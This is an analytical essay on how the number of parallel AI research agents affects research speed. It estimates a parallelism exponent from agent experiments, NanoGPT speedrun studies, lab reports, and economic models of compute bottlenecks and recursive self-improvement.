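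These values measure the effect of adding robots and agents together. The experiments did not include eight agents sharing one robot, where most of the agents would presumably have had to wait. The single agent also had help, since each agent was instructed to start a team of subagents to study different methods. The timing excludes setting up the automatic scoring and resetting of the robots, which takes some human help. Including that time would reduce the speed-up, because a larger fleet does not shorten the setup.

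### One to eight agents in machine-learning contests

The most informative existing data come from *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran groups of one, two, four and eight agents for 72 hours on 30 past machine-learning contests, three times each. Every agent had its own graphics processor. A central program stored solutions and gave each agent one or two to improve or combine. In another arm, eight agents wrote every solution without seeing earlier ones. The scores are average percentile ranks among the human entrants.

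| Hours | One agent | Four sharing | Eight sharing | Eight from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41.3 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 54.7 |
| 24 | 56.8 | 71.2 | 71.8 | 64.0 |
| 72 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 76.0 | 65.2 |

The table gives scores at three times, so we can estimate λ by comparing how long different setups took to reach similar scores. Four agents reached 56.9 in 3 hours, almost exactly what one agent reached in 24 hours. That is an eightfold speed-up, or a λ of 1.5. Eight agents working from scratch reached 64.0 in 24 hours, slightly above what one agent reached in 72 hours, so their λ is about 0.53. Eight sharing agents passed the lone agent's 24-hour score within 3 hours, so their λ is above 1.

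Going from four agents to eight added 3.0 points after 3 hours, 0.6 after 24 and nothing after 72. For the targets that matter late in a run, λ between four and eight agents is therefore close to zero, which a straight line fitted through all the group sizes would hide.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the larger groups' advantage to their wider search, which kept them from getting stuck on one kind of solution. That may well be right, but a lone agent could also alternate between several lines of work. The λ of 1.5 therefore probably reflects the lone agent's overly narrow search more than a general property of groups. The standard errors are also nearly 4 points. The lone agent gained 15.5 points from eight times as much time, so an error of 4 points is equivalent to changing its time by a factor of about 1.7.

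The comparison of the two groups of eight is more reliable because they had the same number of agents and processors. The group that shared solutions improved steadily, while the other plateaued. This suggests that λ depends heavily on what the agents share, so a single measurement can't represent all groups of eight.

### One agent with sixteen processors

SkyPilot, an open-source project for launching computing jobs, tested a single agent running experiments in parallel, so its report is not evidence about parallel agents, though it often looks like it. SkyPilot gave Claude Code 16 GPUs and asked it to improve the training code of a small language model. In eight hours the agent submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 gave valid results. SkyPilot reports that the agent reached its best score nine times as fast as it would have with one GPU.

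This result belongs in the "more processors only" arm. It doesn't measure duplicated ideas, messages or merge conflicts between agents, so it gives no estimate of λ for copies. The 72-hour figure for one processor was also simulated, not measured. The agent completed about 90 experiments an hour with 16 processors, and SkyPilot assumes about 10 an hour with one, so the ninefold speed-up equals the ratio of these rates. The comparison therefore appears to assume that an agent working in sequence would need as many experiments, although it could learn from each result before choosing the next. The report also promotes SkyPilot's product.

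The run's details are still useful for designing a better experiment. The score, in bits per byte (lower is better), fell by 0.022 in the first 200 experiments and by only 0.007 in the next 500. A target score reached early in the run would mostly test how quickly a group can try obvious settings, while one reached near the end would test something closer to research. The agent also noticed that identical code scored about 0.005 better on its three faster processors, because training got further in the five minutes allowed. This difference was larger than the 0.004 gained from the agent's main change to the model's design. If larger groups happened to get more of the faster processors, they would reach a target sooner for reasons unrelated to coordination.

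### The NanoGPT contest as a testbed

Trammell names NanoGPT training as a suitable problem. In the public NanoGPT contest, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 processors. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of the records are credited jointly to a person and an AI agent.

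The target for measuring λ would be a shorter training time, such as 1 percent less than the current record. Each attempt takes under two minutes and has a clear score. The problem resembles real research on training models more closely than most benchmarks do. Muon, an optimiser invented for the contest, was later used to train large models such as Kimi K2.

In a separate cost study, METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1 percent improvement. This figure changed little as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which implies a β near zero over that range. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and the estimate of hours is rough. If the estimate is right, though, groups could start from somewhat different records and still face work that is about as hard.

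Agents ran out of improvements much sooner than people did. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each and up to five days to improve a training-time record of 85.56 seconds. The two best, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, achieved real improvements of about 1.5 and 1 percent. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared in repeated tests. A lone agent from mid-2026 might therefore be unable to reach a 5 percent target, which would leave T(1) undefined. A 1 percent target is feasible but would save less than a second of training time.

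Noise then becomes a serious problem, and it favours large groups because eight agents test more variants than one and are more likely to find one that passes by luck. An experiment that measured the time to the first apparent success would therefore overestimate λ. METR reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times, and a λ experiment would need similar checks. It would also need a rule about which changes count. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 50 to 60 percent of the two best agents' gains, because others were brittle tricks fitted to the exact target.

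The cost study also gives an idea of the budget. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the spending, and each agent had 32 processors. Suppose one agent needs $10,000 to reach the target and λ is 0.67. A group of n agents takes 1/n^0.67 as long as one agent, so it costs n^0.33 times as much. For a single arm, one run each with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 agents would cost about $84,000, and ten repeats about $840,000. A leading developer could easily afford this, but few academic groups could.

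Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger effort. The company let Codex and Claude Code work for two weeks on a version of the contest in which only the optimiser and related settings may change, and the score is the number of training steps. The agents made about 10,000 training runs, using 14,000 processor-hours, and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. Prime Intellect did not vary the number of agents, so the runs can't be used to estimate λ, but they show several ways a measurement could go wrong.

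The agents depended on ideas that people were publishing at the same time. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. Claude Code found one of its most useful techniques in a public contribution only after a restart prompted it to look again. If some groups in a λ experiment saw such a contribution and others didn't, the difference could outweigh the effect of group size, so all groups should work from the same frozen copy of the public record. METR also found, in runs that started from a much older record, that models already knew later solutions from their training data. If every copy remembers the same answer, a second copy adds nothing, and the estimate of λ is too low.

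Interruptions are another source of error. In its first run, Claude Code stopped on its own for a total of about 22 hours and waited for instructions, and people intervened about 100 times across both agents, mostly to check on them. When a lone agent stops, so does the project, but in a group of eight the others continue. Unless software restarts stopped agents immediately, λ will partly measure how often agents stop. The experiment also has to limit subagents, because a run counted as one agent may include many. Codex could run up to 6 in the first session and 50 in later ones.

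### From tens of agents to thousands

Even a precise estimate of λ from small groups can give very inaccurate predictions for large ones. On the project with 5 percent serial work, eight agents are 5.9 times as fast as one, so λ is 0.86. With that value, the predicted speed-up for a thousand agents is about 370 instead of 19.6.

Testing several group sizes can reveal the problem in advance. In this example, the local λ is 0.93 from one agent to two, 0.77 from four to eight and 0.46 from 16 to 32. With enough repeats, the decline is clear by 32 agents. λ is hard to measure precisely over a single doubling because ln 2 is small. With 30 percent variation between runs, it would take about 64 runs at each size to measure λ to within 0.15 over one doubling.

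Wang and colleagues' study provides some direct evidence of a decline. Single teams of 100 agents scored lower after 12 hours than teams of 64 on all four tasks where they tried those sizes. They ran only one to five teams of each size, and final scores don't give a value for λ. Still, a larger team that scores lower after the same time will usually take longer to reach a high target, which means λ is negative over that range.

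The same study shows that splitting the agents into smaller teams can prevent the decline. Ten separate teams of ten scored 8 to 30 percent higher than one team of 100. Agents could share discoveries within each team, while the separation between teams kept all 100 from settling on one solution. Replacing the forum with a manager made the teams perform worse on three tasks, because workers waited for the manager and could share findings only through it. But the advisor that assigned distinct experiments from a summary succeeded, so the effect of a manager probably depends on how it works.

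A value of λ is therefore specific to an arrangement as well as a group size. Hambardzumyan and colleagues offer some evidence that it may carry over from one model to another. They fitted a curve to their Gemini 3.0 results, with one parameter for how much additional agents help. For Gemini 3.1, they kept that parameter and adjusted the others using runs with one and two agents. The curve then predicted the eight-agent scores well, with an R² of 0.92. But its formula assumes that enough agents can approach a perfect score however little time they have. Trammell objects to this assumption, and data from eight agents can't test it.

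Frontier research also differs from these tasks in ways that push λ in opposite directions. A hundred successive NanoGPT runs take about two and a half hours, whereas four successive three-month training runs take a year, however many agents are available. Serial depth will therefore limit large projects more severely. But agents that wait weeks for a result can read many messages without delaying anything, so communication may matter less. Compute for experiments will probably be scarcer too. Most of the experiments here gave each new agent its own processor or robot, but no laboratory could give each of a thousand agents enough processors to train a frontier model.

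Research between these extremes could show which effect is stronger. A developer could repeat the series on models ten and a hundred times as large as NanoGPT's 124 million parameters, using the same agents and arrangement, and see how λ changes with experiment length. It could also repeat the original series each time its agents get a better tool for sharing results or dividing work. If λ then began to fall at 300 agents instead of 30, that would measure how fast Trammell's ceiling rises. The developer would also have to count the time spent developing the tool.

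## What the evidence implies for forecasts of thousands of AI researchers

Nobody has measured λ for groups of thousands of research agents, so forecasts of what such groups could do rest largely on argument. A well-known argument for a large speed-up compares three imaginary companies.

### The slow company and the automated one

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three companies with the same total amount of computing for research. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI developer, the second company is much slower, and the third is much faster.

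| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Quality | No better than today's median | Similar to today's leading companies | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match everything SlowCorp achieves in at most about a tenth of its year. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp brings a similar increase in speed and a larger increase in headcount, so they expect it to make research at least roughly 10 times faster, with a best guess of 20 times.

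Anyone who thinks automation would barely help therefore has to explain why slower staff would hurt so much more than faster staff would help. One possible explanation is that AI research is like a well-watered wheat field, which would yield far less with a hundredth of the water but hardly any more with a hundred times as much. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that AI research is at such a point. They note that the computing used in machine-learning research grew more than ten-million-fold in 12 years, and that there is no obvious reason why returns should start to vanish at exactly human speed.

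SlowCorp is the weak part of the argument. Nobody has seen a company do a year's research in a week, and people who have only a week lose much of it to getting started. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge this. Readers who picture this lost time when they judge SlowCorp will overestimate what faster thinking adds.

### The same twenty insights

Critics have replied that 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and the measured duplication among copies makes this plausible. The counterargument is that even a harsh parallelism penalty leaves a large gain. At λ = 0.4, having 50 times as many workers is equivalent to the original workers going 4.8 times as fast. The penalty does not reduce the additional gain from a 50-fold increase in thinking speed.

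If one group finds one insight in a given time and 1,000 groups find 20 different ones, λ is ln 20 / ln 1,000, or 0.43. The objection therefore implies almost the same λ as the one conceded in the rejoinder.

Greenblatt and Lifland also allowed for a penalty that grows with the workforce. Their figures correspond to a λ of about 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 workers and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, so each of these two increases makes research about three times as fast. But they assume that developers will have overcome the lack of diversity among copies. Today's copies pursue the same ideas unless someone gives them different directions, so even 0.3 could be too high.

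### More copies, faster copies and better copies

Forecasts often state the size of an automated workforce as a number of human researchers, such as the "millions" that Chan and colleagues estimate. That number can combine how many copies run at once, how fast each one works, and how good each one is.

Coordination overhead mainly limits the gain from adding copies. Each additional copy needs useful work that no other copy is doing, and the group has to combine that copy's results with the rest.

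Making copies faster, unlike adding more copies, doesn't increase the share of their time spent on coordination. If a company's 4,000 people did everything 50 times as fast, they would also review code, read messages and settle disagreements 50 times as fast. The company would then move 50 times as fast, except where it had to wait for experiments or for people outside it.

Better copies can choose more promising experiments and so need fewer of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. Coordination overhead limits the value of having 200,000 agents with the same good judgement, since they may all pick the same experiment, but it does not limit how good one agent's judgement can become.

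A developer can use the same hardware to run fewer agents at higher speed. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine that an agent working 50 times as fast as a person would need about ten H100 processors, while one working at human speed would need a fifth of one. Two million processors could then run either 200,000 fast agents or 10 million slow ones. Either workforce would do 2,500 times as much thinking as NormalCorp's 4,000 people, and if λ were 1, the two would be equally productive. At λ = 0.4, the slow agents' thinking would be 23 times as productive as NormalCorp's, and the fast agents' 239 times.

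Coordination overhead thus gives developers a strong reason to make copies faster before adding more of them. The advantage of speed is smaller in practice, because running a model faster usually takes more processors for the same amount of work, which this calculation ignores. Still, a forecast of "10 million researchers" could be wrong by a factor of ten if it omits how fast they work.

Greenblatt and Lifland's 50-fold speed estimate combines faster thinking with a factor of 3 for working around the clock and some allowance for agents being better than people at coordinating and at handing simple tasks to weaker models. If copies coordinate badly, that estimate is also too high.

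### Why the estimates are so much lower than the labour

With λ at 0.3, AutomatedCorp's extra workers and faster thinking together multiply its research labour by about 160, before counting any gain in quality. Yet Greenblatt and Lifland expect research to go only 20 times as fast, presumably mostly because AutomatedCorp has no more experiment compute than NormalCorp.

Amdahl's law shows how this changes the importance of λ. Suppose NormalCorp spends 5 percent of its time on experiments that nobody can shorten, and everything else speeds up with research labour. The table gives the speed-up of the whole company.

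| λ | 50 times as many workers at human speed | 50 times as many workers, each 50 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 14.5 |
| 0.4 | 4.0 | 18.5 |
| 1 | 14.5 | 19.8 |

If the company gets only more workers, the speed-up depends almost entirely on λ. If the workers are also 50 times as fast, even the worst λ in the table reduces the speed-up by only about a quarter, because experiments have become the main limit. The 5 percent share is an illustration, and a larger share would lower the maximum speed-up.

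Interviews with AI researchers support the same conclusion. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine each colleague replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, working 30 times as fast. This would multiply the companies' research labour by 900. In this scenario, compute for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on their own processors.

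| Researcher | Estimate | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years of progress in 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 years of progress in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years of progress in 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 10 years of progress in 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 10 years of progress in 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 |

Coordination overhead can't be the main reason these estimates are so far below 900. Even if 29 of every 30 copies contributed nothing, the remaining one would still think 30 times as fast, and all five estimates are lower than 30. Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to come ten times as fast and later progress to come more slowly.

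The researchers interviewed disagreed widely about coordination. One worried that copies would create work for each other, for instance by "having to review each other's pull requests". Another thought that workers with the same weights might avoid the communication problems of human companies. Their estimates of how much a project would speed up if workers and processors were better allocated ranged from 5 percent to 100-fold. Forethought held the interviews in March 2024 with people it already knew, so they are better evidence of what insiders consider important than of the true speed-up.

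### Whether thinking can replace experiments

More research labour helps a laboratory with fixed compute only if better thinking can take the place of some experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model this by adding experiment compute to the standard research equation:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, K is experiment compute, L is research labour by people or agents, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ equals 1 − β in the notation used earlier. F combines compute and labour into one measure of research effort:

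F(K, L) = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ sets the importance of compute relative to labour. The important quantity is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a lack of compute. If σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling as labour grows, and only more compute can raise it.

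For example, suppose γ is 0.5, compute and labour both start at 1, and labour then rises a thousandfold while compute stays the same.

| σ | Research speed, λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 32 times | 13 times | 4.0 times |
| 2 | 266 times | 66 times | 9.3 times |

If σ is 0.5, perfect coordination could not double the speed of research, but if σ is 2, research with good coordination is almost 30 times faster than with bad coordination. A forecaster therefore needs a rough estimate of σ to know whether λ matters much to the forecast.

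Whether progress accelerates also depends on σ. When σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu find the familiar condition that λ must exceed β. When σ is below 1, λ drops out of the condition. Better software alone could then cause an explosion only if ideas became easier to find as technology advanced, which they consider fairly implausible.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which implies a σ of 2.58. But experiments also became larger as the companies' best models grew. When Whitfill and Wu replaced total compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this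 one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour can't replace such experiments at all.

Neither estimate is secure. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that experiment compute was always a third of training compute, which fixes the number of large experiments in advance. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs 10 percent, though the two sources may not draw the line between research and training in the same place. Calculating the price of compute differently lowered the first estimate to 0.89. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu later wrote with seven other economists,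 calls these findings inconclusive.

Which model is closer to the truth depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Agents could run huge numbers of small experiments with little compute. But one researcher told Forethought that training from human feedback, a standard way to make language models helpful, might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. A laboratory that could test only on small models might have discarded it. A developer could instead aim to build a smaller model, so that it had enough compute for many full-size experiments, but it would give up some of the benefit of its largest training runs.

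### Copies as colleagues

Where λ does matter, forecasts need its value for copies, not for people. Trammell points out that copies can share their starting context and logs and need no onboarding, but that their biases are highly correlated. Both effects come from the copies being the same, so a developer who wants easy sharing and no onboarding has to work to avoid correlated biases.

Better coordination and correlated biases would probably change forecasts in different ways. Trammell describes the improvement in coordination as a large one-time jump. Suppose a group of copies is twice as productive as a group of equally able people of the same size, whatever that size is. At λ = 0.4, this is worth as much as having 5.7 times as many people. But going from a thousand copies to a million would still make research only 16 times as fast, just as it would for people. Correlated biases do more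 damage as the group grows, because the thousandth copy is less likely than the tenth to have an idea nobody has tried.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* bases a sceptical forecast largely on coordination overhead. It argues that loss and repetition increase with the amount of compute and the number of agents applied to a problem, and predicts that AI progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect. The experiments with up to about a hundred agents give this forecast some support, since several groups stopped improving or got worse as they grew. However, splitting one large team into separate small ones prevented some of the decline, which is a reason to doubt the forecast. A forecast based on the number of agents is also of little use for predicting the effect of faster or better ones.

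### What the laboratories report

Developers already run agents in numbers that forecasts once treated as hypothetical. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. By the company's own measure, Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development that month, though none of the work was fully autonomous.

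People still direct the work of these 30,000 agents, and most agents presumably handle separate tasks for different employees. Few of them therefore need each other's results, and they probably don't form a single team. In that case, the employees do much of the coordinating, and the number of agents is weak evidence of how well 30,000 copies could pursue one research programme by themselves.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas until June agents had worked fewer total hours than people. Experiments per researcher reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's compute also grew significantly over that time, so agents may not explain the increase. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful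 tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise less than these measures.

Such figures are not enough to work out λ. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a researcher's, OpenAI would have 4.1 times as much labour as before, and with λ at 0.4 its research would go 1.8 times as fast. If an agent's workday were worth only 36 percent of a researcher's and λ were 0.75, the result would be the same. Even an exact measurement of the company's pace would not show whether coordination losses were severe or the agents were mediocre. A shortage of experiment compute could also produce the same speedup.

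An episode in August suggests that such a shortage exists. OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run the Astra model after finding that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the processors allocated to reinforcement-learning experiments (training by trial and error) on models of that class fell by 59 percent. Experiments on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, so adding agents to propose more might have helped little.

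Anthropic also reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents must have more than doubled each Anthropic researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Even if he is right, Anthropic's overall pace would double only if experiments and decisions kept up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that delegation to AI is speeding up the company's work, but that AI can't yet develop its own successor autonomously.

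### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in its September 2026 version, examines whether AI progress now speeds itself up without more people or processors. It measures capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It estimates from past data that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points, and assumes that research effort must double to offset the difficulty of the next doubling. Progress therefore slows unless each 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which works out at an increase of about 15 percent per point.

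The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Anthropic employees surveyed in 2026 reported that Claude made them four times as productive. If all of that gain came over those 16 points, productivity rose about 9 percent per point. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the feedback loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they think it is getting stronger. In a July note, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says that its researchers can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

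This calculation doesn't isolate coordination overhead either. λ enters through the assumption, based on laboratories staffed by people, that doubling research effort is enough for the next doubling of efficiency. If λ were half as high for copies, the threshold would rise from 15 to about 31 percent per point. Coordination may also affect the 9 percent, but we can't tell how from the survey. An engineer who runs four agents notices the time they save but may not notice the merge conflicts they cause for a colleague. And if the fourfold gain is too high because people overrate their tools, we could correct it and still not know how well agents work together.

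The economists suggest experiments that could separate these effects. A laboratory could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, using agents to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. To isolate the effect of coordination, an experiment would hold the model and the compute constant, vary only the number of agents on each team, and count the improvements that make it into the next production model. A company already running 30,000 agents could start by changing how it assigns them.
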